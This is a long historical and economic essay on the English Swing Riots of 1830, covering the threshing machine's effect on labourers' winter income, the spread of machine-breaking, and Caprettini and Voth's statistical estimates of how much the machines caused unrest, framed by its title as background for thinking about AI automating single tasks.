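# The Swing Riots of 1830 and resistance to AI that takes over single tasks

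## Hand threshing, the threshing machine and the riots of 1830

The Swing Riots were a wave of machine-breaking, arson and wage protest in the English countryside that peaked in the autumn of 1830. Most of the rioters were farm labourers. Their best-known target was the threshing machine, which did in weeks the work that had kept them employed through the winter. The riots take their name from "Captain Swing", the invented signature on threatening letters that farmers and others received that autumn. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), an economic study of the riots, calls them the largest wave of unrest in English history. The threshing machine is a case of task displacement, in which a machine takes over one task within a job, whether or not the whole job disappears. Labourers still ploughed, hoed and reaped after the machine came. Violence on this scale has rarely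 followed such a change, so the case is relevant to how workers may respond as artificial intelligence takes over tasks in their own jobs.

### The labourer's winter

Threshing means beating harvested grain to loosen it from the husk. Until the 1780s labourers did it by hand with a flail, a wooden handle with a shorter stick hinged to its end, which they swung overhead and down onto corn spread on a barn floor. The work was heavy, monotonous and dusty. But it employed labourers indoors for most of the months between autumn and spring, when the harvest was in and there was little to do outdoors. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, put threshing at about half of all labour on English farms from November to March. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that it provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury, quoted by Caprettini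 and Voth, described a parish without machines where twenty-three barns gave at least fifteen men threshing work until May.

Few of these men had land of their own. By 1800 English farming was commercial, and the tenants of large farms sold most of what they grew and hired workers. Some workers were servants on yearly contracts, who often ate at the farmer's table. Others were day labourers, paid only for the days the farmer needed them. Over the half-century before 1830, farmers moved towards shorter hirings and payment in cash alone, which left more families at risk when winter work was scarce.

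Such families had once had the right to graze a cow or a few sheep on common land, which added to what they earned in wages. Between 1770 and 1830, enclosure converted some six million acres of commons into private holdings. A household that lost its grazing had only wages to live on. Historians still disagree about whether enclosure did more harm than good, since enclosed land also grew more food and, by some accounts, employed more people.

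Labourers who could not live on their wages could turn to poor relief. Under the Poor Laws, each parish, the local unit of English government, supported its own poor through a local tax on people who owned or rented land. Officials called overseers handled the payments. People could claim relief only in the parish where they had a "settlement", which they gained by birth, marriage or apprenticeship. A labourer who left to look for work elsewhere therefore could not claim relief while he was away.

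Poor relief also meant that a farmer who stopped hiring threshers kept all the savings in wages, while every ratepayer in the parish helped to feed the men he had let go. Macdonald, in *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*, quotes the agricultural writer William Marshall, who in 1815 called the machines "parochial evils" in districts with plenty of workers, even if large farmers found them profitable.

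### Meikle's machine and its slow journey south

Inventors tried for half a century to replace the flail before anyone succeeded. The period accounts in The Roots of Progress' *Early threshing machines* describe a 1730s device by Michael Menzies in which a water wheel drove a set of ordinary flails. It threshed a great deal of corn, but the flails soon broke at the speed it required. A later machine rubbed the grain out instead of beating it, and bruised the grain so badly that it lost much of its market value.

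Andrew Meikle, of East Lothian in Scotland, built a working threshing machine in 1786. A worker laid the unthreshed corn on a sloping platform and fed it between two small rollers. A large revolving drum then struck it upward with fixed bars, called scutchers, which knocked the grain loose, and grain and straw fell together in a heap. Macdonald, in *The Early Threshing Machine in Northumberland*, attributes the advance to the fixed bars and the size of the drum, which let the machine beat fast and hard without wrecking itself. Within three years builders had added a circular rake that shook the last grains out of the straw, and larger versions also drove winnowing machines that blew away the chaff. Horses walking in a circle usually supplied the power, though some farms used water, wind or, later, steam. Macdonald describes the machine as easily the most complex and expensive equipment on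 any farm of its time. It cost £100 to £150 and sometimes far more, when £15 would have been an exorbitant price for a plough.

Scottish and northern farmers adopted the threshing machine quickly. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, counts 61 machines in one Scottish district, the Carse of Gowrie, in 1793–94, and finds them standard by 1815 on most large grain farms in southern Scotland and northern England. Farmers in the southern corn counties held back. They complained that their farms were too small, that the machine broke straw they could have sold in London, and that corn cut with a scythe went into the machine sideways. Macdonald regards the complaints about straw and scythes as quibbles and explains the farmers' reluctance by the price of labour. A Durham farmer wrote in 1791 that he could hardly get a man to work on the land, because the nearby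 ports paid so much more for a few hours of loading coal. A machine could do the work he struggled to hire men for. In the south, where men were plentiful and cheap, it saved little, and southern builders tried to make it profitable by building smaller versions. They took out most of the 21 patents for threshing machines between 1789 and 1817. Village craftsmen meanwhile assembled imitations from bought castings. Many of these cheap machines worked badly, which gave the invention a poor reputation in the south.

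War with France, from 1793 to 1815, made farm labour scarcer and gave farmers more reason to use threshing machines. At the peak in 1813 the army and navy held more than 350,000 men, or 10 to 14 per cent of the adult male labour force by Voth and colleagues' estimate. Day labourers had made up 43 per cent of army recruits. An official survey of Dorset in 1812 gave "a scarcity of labourers" as the main reason why farmers there had put up threshing machines. Voth and colleagues compared recruitment records with newspaper evidence of machines across more than 10,000 parishes, and found that labour-saving machines spread faster where the forces took more men. Turnip cutters and other devices that saved no labour did not, so it is unlikely that the areas with more recruits were simply keener on new devices of any kind.

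Peace ended the labour shortage, but the threshing machines remained. According to Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the fullest recent narrative used here, nearly a third of a million soldiers came home in 1816 and 1817, just as farm prices collapsed.

It is uncertain how many more machines southern farmers then acquired. Caprettini and Voth describe adoption as accelerating after 1810, as the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and Griffin reports a marked increase by 1822. Macdonald is more sceptical, because wages dropped after the war while machines and horses stayed expensive, and nobody patented a threshing machine between 1818 and 1840. Portable machines partly reconcile the two views. Their owners carted them from farm to farm and charged by the quantity threshed, so a farmer who could never justify spending £150 on a machine could still hire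 one for a few days. Even where labour was cheap, faster threshing let him sell while prices were high and kept the grain from sitting in the barn for months within reach of thieves and rats.

### What the machine took from a winter's income

Caprettini and Voth calculate that the threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about 5 when driven by horses and by about 10 when driven by water. According to figures from the middle of the century, six men with a two-horse machine could thresh more than 160 bushels of wheat in a ten-hour day, or about 27 bushels each, while a man with a flail could thresh five or six.

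The effect on earnings is a matter of arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of a labourer's winter income that comes from threshing, and let *a* be the number of times the machine multiplies output per worker. The harvest is no larger than before, so threshing it now takes only 1/*a* of the former days of work, and the remaining fraction, 1 − 1/*a*, disappears. If the daily wage stays the same, and the labourers share the remaining work equally and find no other, each of them loses this fraction of his winter income:

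*s*(1 − 1/*a*)

With *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40 per cent. Water power, with *a* = 10, raises it only to 45 per cent, because the horse-driven machine has already removed four-fifths of the work. The share *s* matters much more. A man who earned a fifth of his winter income by threshing (*s* = 0.2) would lose 16 per cent to the horse-driven machine.

Equal sharing is a generous assumption. A farmer who had employed ten men to thresh by hand might instead keep two and turn away the other eight. The average loss would still be 40 per cent, but those eight would each lose half their winter income while the other two lost nothing.

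The men often lost more than the formula implies, because farmers gave much of the remaining work to women and boys, who were paid less. In the example, the men's loss rises from 40 to 45 per cent if women and boys do half of that work, and to 50 per cent if they do all of it. Some of the money the men lost still went to their own households, but at a lower rate of pay.

The Poor Law Commission's survey of 1832 includes evidence from Burnham in Buckinghamshire that is close to the worked example. The witness said that a machine threshed in two months what had taken the men ten, and that farmers cut their workforce "directly they began working them". He also said that wages had not changed, so the adjustment came through days of work, as the formula assumes.

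The average effect across the country was milder. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment in 1834 as 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures seem to measure the excess over summer, since the average winter rate in their data is 12.8 per cent. A gap of two points is small compared with a 40 per cent loss of income, but Clark's figure of a half is an upper estimate, many farms in a parish with a machine still used the flail, and a count of the unemployed can miss men on short time.

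Collins argues that labourers preferred slow work at low wages because it lasted longer, and that in hard times the threshing floor was a man's "little freehold", which kept him off poor relief. Some parish authorities agreed and paid farmers a subsidy to keep using the flail.

### From Kent across the south and east

Labourers in the south opposed the machines almost as soon as they arrived. In 1791 labourers at Wimbledon, then a village outside London, threatened a farmer who had installed a machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' corn with it. In April 1816 crowds broke machines near Colchester and in Suffolk, and in early March 1822 crowds destroyed or dismantled at least twenty machines in four days near the border of Norfolk and Suffolk. Neither outbreak spread beyond its region.

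The rising of 1830 followed poor harvests and began weeks after a revolution in Paris had alarmed the English authorities. Griffin dates the first attack to 24 August, when some two dozen men broke a threshing machine at Wingmore, a hamlet near Elham in east Kent. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose *Captain Swing* (1969) remains the standard history, place it four days later, on the night of 28 August, at Lower Hardres. They thought the outbreak came without warning, whereas Griffin traces it to long-running local disputes over the machines. In his account, the gang of labourers, artisans and small farmers first went round the farms with a warning. Some farmers stopped using their machines, and the gang attacked those who did not.

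Nobody stopped the Elham protesters for four weeks. Magistrates did not meet until 22 September, and arrests began on 27 September. After breaking machines for the last time on 1 October, the protesters turned to arson and threats. Two people near Dover received letters in the post signed "Swing", the first known use of the name. A Kent journalist took it to refer to the swinging stick of the flail. There was no real Captain Swing, and no central organisation was behind the letters.

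The trial of the first machine-breakers helped spread the movement beyond its valley. The court could have had the men transported to a penal colony for seven years, but it gave them four days in gaol. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication. Machine-breaking spread to the country around Ash. Further west, between Maidstone and Sittingbourne, crowds gathered to demand higher wages. Two politically active shoemakers from Maidstone then led groups through west Kent and into the Weald, the wooded district that Kent shares with Sussex.

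In the Weald, threshing machines became a minor issue. Many parishes there had chronic unemployment, and people wanted better pay, more generous poor relief and decent treatment from the officials who administered it. Protests began at Battle on 1 November. Four days later, the people of nearby Brede wheeled their assistant overseer out of the parish, followed by a large number of women and children. Small farmers often supported the labourers, on condition that the crowd also pressed the clergy to reduce tithes, the share of farm produce due to the Church. Between 8 and 14 November, people rose up in almost every parish in the Weald and south-west Kent.

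Machine-breaking became widespread again further west. It spread from the Chichester area into Hampshire on 18 November, and crowds were out in Wiltshire the next day. The movement had taken about twelve weeks to spread this far from Elham. In Hampshire, Berkshire and Wiltshire it was largely over within another week, partly because the government now sent troops readily and magistrates swore in many special constables.

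That week was the most destructive of the uprising in central southern England. Gangs went from farm to farm, broke the threshing machines, demanded higher wages and relief, and often asked farmers to pay them for breaking the machines. In Hampshire they wrecked two machinery factories, at Fordingbridge and Upper Clatford. In the wooded east of the county, where threshing machines were scarce, crowds destroyed the workhouses at Headley and Selborne instead.

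From there the rising spread to Dorset, Gloucestershire and Oxfordshire. In Buckinghamshire crowds broke the machinery of paper mills around High Wycombe. Separate outbreaks occurred across the eastern counties, where people remembered the unrest of 1816 and 1822 and hardly used the name Swing. Protesters broke threshing machines on the north coast of Norfolk, in Essex and in Huntingdonshire, while in Lincolnshire they relied heavily on arson. The open gatherings had mostly ended by early December, though arson continued for months and in some districts for years. Courts tried nearly 2,000 people. The rioters burned and broke a great deal of property, but the only person recorded as killed during the riots was a rioter.

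### How many riots, and how many machines

Counts of the unrest vary widely. Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, and 514 attacks on threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Their data come from the Family and Community Historical Research Society, which searched judicial records and newspapers and published the results in 2005. Hobsbawm and Rudé had earlier counted about 1,475 incidents. Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* summarises their figures as over 400 agricultural machines, around 350 cases of arson and more than 350 riots, and calls them conservative. Macdonald, also using Hobsbawm and Rudé's book, gives 390 threshing machines in 21 counties.

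The counts differ partly because they include different things. Some cover all farm machinery and others only threshing machines. A count of attacks can include some that did not destroy their target, and totals are higher when they include arson and threatening letters. The number of counties depends on how much unrest a county needed to be included. Hobsbawm and Rudé found Swing in 37, but they included Herefordshire because of two letters, and Lancashire because of one strike and five political demonstrations. They classed 16 of the 37 as only marginally affected, which leaves 21, the number Macdonald uses.

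The rest of the difference comes from more thorough searches of the records. Griffin judges that Hobsbawm and Rudé badly undercounted broken machines, above all in Kent and Sussex, where the movement began, and a later study of Lincolnshire found the same problem there. Hobsbawm and Rudé's ranking, with 97 machines destroyed in Wiltshire, 75 in Berkshire and 45 in Hampshire, may therefore partly reflect where records were better as well as where crowds broke more machines. The higher totals are more reliable, though they probably still miss incidents that no newspaper or court recorded. Even so, 86 per cent of the 9,674 parishes that Caprettini and Voth examine had no riot, 11 per cent had one or two, and about 3.5 per cent had three or more.

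## What machine-breakers were trying to achieve

Machine-breaking is the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers, whatever their motive. Griffin's broader definition includes threats and plans, and covers any mechanical device that performed a task, however simple. In 1816 crowds in Suffolk broke mole ploughs, which saved labour in draining heavy land, and after 1830 labourers who were used to sickles broke scythes. Machine-breakers had three main motives, often mixed. Some wanted to remove machines that took their work, some to press employers over wages by damaging their property, and some to hold employers to customary standards of fair dealing.

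### Three motives

The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London wanted to get rid of a new loom that let one man do nearly as much work as twenty could without it. In 1675 they rioted for four days, breaking and burning these looms.

The miners of Long Benton, near Newcastle, went on strike in March 1789. They destroyed the gear at the pithead and set fire to a pit, and strikers smashed the pumping engines at other collieries to make sure that all work stopped. This machinery replaced no workers, and the miners' own jobs depended on it because it made deep mining possible. Breaking it made sense only as a way to make the dispute expensive for the owners.

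In February 1811 framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, entered workshops at Arnold in Nottinghamshire and removed the jack-wires, small parts that the frames needed to work. They broke nothing at first, and left the wires in local churches as security for the good behaviour of the hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters. The knitters wanted fair prices, payment in cash instead of goods, and a trade limited to workers who had served an apprenticeship. They also objected to larger frames being used to make cheap, low-quality stockings. When the hosiers did not comply, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames in one night in March.

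Knitters had used frames for about two centuries and depended on them for their living. Their demand for fair prices was partly an ordinary wage dispute, but they were asking employers to return to rules they believed already bound both sides.

### Collective bargaining by riot

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) argued against historians who still described machine-breaking as frenzied and pointless. He distinguished hostility to new machines from wrecking as a means of pressure, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". In his view, the second was how workers conducted trade disputes before they had lasting trade unions.

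His argument starts from how weavers and knitters worked, alone or in small groups, in cottages scattered over many villages. They had no strike funds, and an employer could usually find someone poor enough to take the work they refused. Breaking a frame guaranteed a stoppage, at least for a while, because nobody could work it. The town clerk of Nottingham explained this in 1814 when he reported a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the firm's knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt it just by withdrawing their labour. Other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought frame-breaking was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms.

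Workers also destroyed other property if its loss would hurt the owner more. They spoiled wool, cut cloth in the loom and burned barns. The threat alone was often enough. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners on the Tyne and Wear could reduce wages without risking the destruction of the mines and their machinery.

Hobsbawm credits the Northumberland miners' riots of the 1740s with a sizeable rise in wages, and those of 1765 with winning miners the freedom to change employer when their yearly contract ended. He claims only that rioting worked at least as well as any other method open to such workers. This is plausible, although most of his examples are disputes that the workers won or settled.

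Hobsbawm's argument explains the machine-breaking at Long Benton better than the breaking of threshing machines. The miners lost wages until the owner repaired the broken pump, whereas labourers who broke a threshing machine gained work almost at once, because the farmer still had corn to thresh. They therefore had reason to break the machine even if they wanted nothing else from him. Hobsbawm himself described the rising of 1830 as "essentially a major offensive against farm-machinery".

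### What workers held against a machine

Workers who opposed a machine rarely objected to invention itself. Hobsbawm points out that coal miners, who were famous for rioting, did not organise against blasting with explosives, which raised their output without changing the coal-cutter's position. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, crowds spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

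Griffin goes further and argues that protesters objected to what machines did to work and to relations between employers and workers. One of his best examples is the scribbling engine, which drew out fleece into long fibres ready for spinning. In Yorkshire, where scribbling was one of several jobs that a journeyman did in a clothier's workshop, workers broadly accepted the engine after some early opposition in the 1780s. In the West Country, scribbling was the whole trade of specialist men, so the engine threatened their entire living, and they resisted fiercely when a manufacturer at Bradford-upon-Avon tried to introduce it in 1791.

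Labourers also resented losing the remaining work to women and children. Griffin argues that a man who then had to ask the parish for support lost his standing as a provider as well as his wages.

Griffin concludes that novelty was rarely the reason workers broke machines. The main waves of machine-breaking, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, coincided with slumps, and many of the machines had been in use for years. Crowds in West Sussex attacked threshing machines in 1830, nearly forty years after a farm at Bignor, in the same county, installed one.

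This long delay is weaker evidence about motive than it first appears. As Griffin notes, grumbling and threats were seldom recorded, and the labourers of Wimbledon objected to a threshing machine as soon as it arrived in 1791. A man might also tolerate a machine while he could find other winter work and turn against it when he could not. The slump would then explain when he acted, but his reason would still be that the machine had taken his threshing.

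### The Luddites

The Swing rioters are usually compared to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816 and took their name from a mythical leader, Ned or General Ludd. But the Luddites were mostly skilled workers, and they attacked several kinds of machine for different reasons.

In the Midlands the movement began with the knitters of Arnold and remained largely a dispute over prices and the rules of the trade. That November, at Bulwell, a crowd forced its way into a hosier's house after one of its members had been shot dead. They destroyed all his wide frames, which let employers replace men with lower-paid women, but left the standard frames intact.

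Yorkshire Luddism was closer to a fight over a single task. Croppers there, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth with hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire, crowds broke power looms amid food riots and agitation for political reform, and historians struggle to separate the motives.

Navickas argues in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* that workers who broke machines usually chose their targets with care and combined the attacks with negotiation and strikes. She rejects the idea that machine-breaking was a desperate last resort. Highly skilled cloth finishers such as the croppers also had some control over who could enter their trade, but farm labourers in the south had much less to bargain with in 1830.

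### Swing and the automation of one task

Much of what the crowds did supports describing the Swing Riots as violence against the automation of one task, threshing. The gang at Elham spared farmers who stopped using their machines. The first "Swing" letter was a demand that a farmer put away his threshing machine by the following Monday. Even employers understood the demand. A magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that farmers whose machines had survived were putting them out in the open for the crowds to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them.

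The number of attacks is less impressive. In *Captain Swing*, a retrospect on Hobsbawm and Rudé's book of the same name, Randall (2009) compares their totals with those of the later Family and Community Historical Research Society project.

| | Hobsbawm and Rudé | Later project |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,475 | 3,283 |
| Threshing-machine breaking | 390 | 539 |
| Arson | 316 | 1,292 |
| Wage riots | 162 | 284 |
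| Robbery | 219 | 252 |
| "Swing" letters | 99 | 272 |

Machine-breaking makes up about 26 per cent of incidents in the older count and 16 per cent in the newer one. Caprettini and Voth's rounder figures, from the same project, imply about 17 per cent. The share fell mainly because researchers found four times as many fires. Without the fires, machine-breaking accounts for 34 per cent of the older total and 27 per cent of the newer one. In the newer count it is almost twice as common as wage riots. When labourers gathered openly in crowds in 1830, breaking threshing machines was one of the main things they did.

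These shares are also a poor measure of motive. Randall warns that a single label hides how an incident developed, because a crowd might set out peacefully and change its mood when a farmer resisted, other groups joined or people began drinking. A fire might have been aimed at the threshing machine inside the barn, and a crowd that broke a machine in the morning might have spent the afternoon bargaining over wages.

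At Kintbury and Hungerford in Berkshire, these aims were closely combined. In *Finding Captain Swing*, Jones (2009) reconstructs the events from official and parish records. On 21 November 1830, a parish overseer at Kintbury locked up a vagrant who had asked for relief. Labourers freed the man, and that evening a crowd of about 200 began breaking threshing machines on nearby farms. They had the machines of Charles Dundas, the local MP, brought into the village and destroyed there. They usually asked for £2 per machine as payment for the work. When one householder offered only £1, someone in the crowd objected that breaking machines was hard work.

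The next day they joined a second crowd at Hungerford. On the way into town, the men wrecked the ironwork at a foundry, although they had been told it made no threshing machines. One of the leaders, an apprentice blacksmith, had said he would like to bring down all the foundries. The local vicar reported that crowds seemed to hate ploughs with cast-iron shares as much as threshing machines. Five delegates from each place then negotiated in the town hall. The Hungerford men won two shillings a day until Lady Day, 25 March, and two shillings and sixpence after that. The Kintbury men demanded the same, plus £5 on the spot.

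Local government helps to explain the mixture. In both places the vestry, the meeting that ran the parish, had taken control of much of the labour market. In 1818 the Hungerford vestry cut wages to nine shillings a week and resolved to share out the parish's labourers among its ratepayers. The owners of threshing machines were often the people who set wages and granted relief. Of the 14 named targets at Kintbury, 11 were vestrymen, but they were mostly substantial farmers and landowners too, so the list cannot show whether the crowd chose them for their machines or for their part in running the parish. The labourers' two grievances were hard to separate, because a man who lost his threshing work needed higher pay for his remaining days or more relief, and he had to ask the same people for both. The wage demands are therefore compatible with anger at the machines, but do not prove it.

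### The historians' dispute

Hobsbawm and Rudé, in their 1969 book, treated machine-breaking as the core of Swing. They thought the labourers also had the wider aim of defending the customary rights of the poor and restoring a stable social order. They looked for class-consciousness and found little. Other historians have since given more weight to radical politics. Andrew Charlesworth mapped the riots and found that they followed main roads more closely than Hobsbawm and Rudé had thought. He inferred that radical craftsmen in roadside towns and villages may have helped to spread them. Even at Elham, where the attacks focused most narrowly on threshing machines, one rioter reportedly said they would turn on the parsons the next year and "make war upon the Statesmen" the year after.

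Jones doubts that Swing was a movement. A movement, as he uses the word, works towards a particular end, but the rioters of 1830 had "a multitude of ends", nearly all rooted in local disputes. He objects to historians who assume a movement existed and then call its members backward for lacking a programme. He makes the case well for Kintbury and Hungerford, but purely local quarrels do not explain why crowds in so many counties broke the same kind of machine within a few weeks. Jones allows for some influence between places, which he compares to overlapping ripples in a pond.

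The letters signed "Swing" are poor evidence of the machine-breakers' motives. Jones finds that labourers probably did not write many of them. In December, newspapers announced the arrest of "Captain Swing" in Suffolk. The man was Joseph Saville, a dealer in plaited straw, who had been throwing the letters from a carriage and reportedly had hundreds more with him. The authorities decided he was a harmless eccentric.

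On 30 November 1830 someone set fire to two stacks outside Carlisle, and witnesses and newspapers blamed Swing. Hobsbawm and Rudé later described the fires as a political reprisal and noted the arrest of three radical weavers. Navickas, in *Captain Swing in the North*, found in the trial evidence that the fires were instigated by a petty criminal whom the chief constable was paying to watch local radicals. The crowd that gathered cut the pipes of the fire engines and pushed the chief constable towards the flames. Threshing machines played no part in these events, and Navickas concludes that the crowd's main target was the city's police commission.

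### A test of target and motive

From here on, an act counts as targeted resistance to task displacement only if the machine attacked did a task that the attackers, or the people they acted for, had earned money doing. The attackers must also have wanted the machine out of use because it had taken over that task, even if they wanted other things as well. The best evidence of motive is what the attackers demanded beforehand, what they left alone, and whether they stopped once the owner gave up the machine.

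The Spitalfields weavers and the Elham gang meet both criteria, and the Long Benton miners meet neither. The Hampshire crowds that pulled down workhouses don't meet the criterion for targets, because these buildings were not machines that had taken their work, even if losing threshing work had made some of them poor enough to need relief.

In some cases the target fits but the motive is doubtful. At Ditchingham in Norfolk in 1822, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break a threshing machine. Griffin cites him as an example of the smaller farmers who could not compete with large farms that used the machines. Goose was fighting a competitor, while the men he bribed may have wanted the threshing work, the money or both.

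When fire destroyed a barn at Birstall in Yorkshire in May 1812, the postmaster of Leeds thought the threshing machine inside was the target. He blamed the croppers, who did not thresh for a living. Navickas quotes the diary of a farmer a few miles away, who believed that no farm labourer in his neighbourhood was out of work. Nobody has established who set the fire or why.

The test is strict enough to miss some genuine cases. A labourer who burned a farmer's haystack because the farmer used a threshing machine had the motive but attacked a different target, and arsonists were seldom caught, so their reasons usually went unrecorded. The Swing acts that could pass are the 539 recorded attacks on threshing machines, minus any that crowds made only to press for wages, plus an unknown number of fires that labourers set to destroy a machine.

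## Whether threshing machines caused the riots

Crowds that told a farmer to stop using his threshing machine and then broke it had a fairly clear motive. But most incidents of 1830–32 were fires, letters, wage demands and the like, which low pay and hunger might have caused even without machines. Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without the machines to estimate how much the machines contributed. Their study of 9,674 parishes in England and Wales is the main statistical evidence that the machines caused unrest. It is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how many riots each machine caused.

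### Locating the machines and the riots

Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 usable advertisements from 466 parishes. Most offered a farm for sale or lease and listed a machine among its equipment, like the advertisement in the *Sherborne Mercury* in July 1829 for a farm at Ashprington in Devon. In an 1808 notice, the manufacturer William Forge listed his past customers and their villages.

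They added machines from the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of county surveys for the Board of Agriculture. The later volumes had a chapter on threshing machines that listed many owners. Together the two sources give an average of 0.062 machines per parish, or about 600 in all. Nearly 95 per cent of parishes have no recorded machine, and fewer than 1 per cent have more than one.

Caprettini and Voth take their data on riots from the Family and Community Historical Research Society's database, edited by Michael Holland. They count every incident in it from August 1830 to December 1832, so a "riot" in their figures can be a crowd of hundreds, a burned haystack or a threatening letter. The total is nearly 3,000, an average of 0.308 per parish.

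### Riots with and without a recorded machine

At least one riot took place in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others. Parishes with machines might have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also used regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while holding others constant:

riots = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × machines + *β*₂ × log(population density) + other controls + error

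The other controls are the share of workers in agriculture, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. The coefficient *β*₁ is the number of extra riots associated with each recorded machine. It is 0.389, or 0.353 when the comparison is only between parishes in the same broad region. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.071 in both cases, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

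The relationship holds when Caprettini and Voth change their method. With controls for enclosure and for unusual weather in 1830, the coefficient is 0.40 to 0.44. When they measure only whether a parish had any riot, each machine raises the probability of a riot by 9 to 11 percentage points. The results also hold when they compare parishes within the same county.

Even so, the machines and all the controls in the regression together account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the number of riots between parishes. If 600 machines each added 0.39 riots, they would have caused about 230 of the nearly 3,000. But the true number of machines was far higher than 600, so this estimate does not show that they were a minor cause.

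Caprettini and Voth estimate that of the 0.389 extra riots per machine, 0.097 were attacks on threshing machines and 0.292 were other incidents. Crowds could break machines only where there were some, but fires, letters and other protests were also more common near machines. Caprettini and Voth conclude that the machines were a catalyst for unrest in general. Some of these fires and protests may have been responses to lost threshing work, even though the attackers left the machine alone. But parishes with machines would also have had more protest of every kind if they were more discontented for some other reason.

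### Clay soil as an instrument

A simple comparison could mislead for two main reasons. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would make the machines look less harmful than they were. Other conditions, such as large farms with many poorly paid workers, may have led to both machines and riots, which would make the machines look more harmful than they were. As an example of the first problem, Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men to employ that he dug his land with spades instead of ploughing it. His case shows that surplus labour could discourage a farmer from saving work, but he may not have feared a riot.

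To get around both problems, Caprettini and Voth use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. They chose the share of a parish's land that is heavy, clay-rich soil.

Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, according to Hobsbawm and Rudé. Clay can make excellent wheat land, but most British clay holds water and is hard to work, according to an agricultural dictionary of 1844, so British farmers grew wheat more readily on light soils. Parishes with more clay should therefore have had less wheat, fewer threshing machines and, if the machines caused riots, fewer riots. Neither farmers nor rioters influenced where the clay was. Caprettini and Voth measure it from a modern geological map, because the material beneath the topsoil has hardly changed since 1830.

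They then run two regressions. In the first, a parish with only heavy soil has 0.034 fewer recorded machines than an otherwise similar parish with none. In the second, it has 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the missing machines must account for all the missing riots, and the effect of one machine is the ratio of the two numbers:

−0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

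The version that compares parishes within regions gives about 6.6. Both figures are more than sixteen times the estimates from ordinary regression.

### Checks on the instrument

The method fails if clay parishes differed from others in some way that itself affected unrest. Caprettini and Voth found no significant relationship between heavy soil and spending on poor relief, occupations, population density, the sex ratio or the share of land under cereals.

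Distance from Elham is an exception. The instrumental regressions control for how well a parish's climate suited cereals, and with that control, parishes with only heavy soil lie about 11 per cent further from Elham. Riots were much more common near Elham, so these parishes could have had fewer riots partly because of their distance rather than their soil. The regressions also control for distance, which should remove most of the problem, though straight-line distance is a crude measure of how the unrest spread.

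Caprettini and Voth also asked whether clay parishes had less unrest before the machines spread. They searched newspapers from 1750 to 1829 and found 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. The table below comes from the version of their analysis with the most controls and counts only arson and machine attacks in every period. The third column gives the difference between a parish with only heavy soil and one with none, measured against the years before 1800.

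| Period | Average incidents per parish | Difference on heavy soil | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 1810s | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 1820s | 0.055 | −0.009 | 0.015 |
| 1830–32 | 0.176 | −0.117 | 0.018 |

Soil made no detectable difference to the number of incidents before 1830, but a large difference in 1830–32. This supports the instrument, but less than it seems to. So few incidents were recorded before 1820 that soil could hardly have made a measurable difference. The estimate for the 1820s is so uncertain that the relationship could have been as strong then, relative to the number of incidents, as in 1830–32. The early incidents also come from a newspaper search in which the researchers read only about a third of the articles on machine attacks, while the later ones come from Holland's fuller database.

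Parishes with more recorded threshing machines had no more arson and machine-breaking than others in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, but they had clearly more from the 1820s. Caprettini and Voth take this as a sign that the machines gradually made life worse in the countryside. The timing also makes it unlikely that farmers bought the machines because their workers were already violent.

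### Why 6.4 riots per machine is too many

If 600 machines had each caused 6.4 riots, there would have been about 3,800 riots, about 800 more than took place. The estimate of 6.4 therefore cannot be the average effect of the machines that Caprettini and Voth recorded.

One problem with using newspaper advertisements to count threshing machines is that they missed many of them. Caprettini and Voth note that crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but that newspapers had carried advertisements mentioning the machines in only 36 of these, or 11 per cent. A machine appeared in the newspapers mainly when its farm was for sale or to let. The portable machines that contractors took from farm to farm were especially easy to miss, because they did not belong to the farms where they worked. Records of attacks cannot be used to add the missing machines, because they would add them only in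 parishes that rioted, which would create a link between machines and riots even if none existed.

Missing machines inflate the ratio because they shrink the number on the bottom. Let *c* be the share of machines that the records include, and suppose that it is the same everywhere. The true difference in machines between clay and other parishes is then 0.034/*c*, while the difference in riots is still 0.218. The effect of each actual machine is

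0.218 ÷ (0.034/*c*) ≈ 6.4*c*

With *c* = 0.11, this is about 0.7 riots per machine. This figure is only an illustration, because the 11 per cent is a share of parishes rather than machines, comes only from parishes where crowds attacked machines, and leaves out the county surveys. But the calculation shows that the true effect of a machine could be a small fraction of 6.4.

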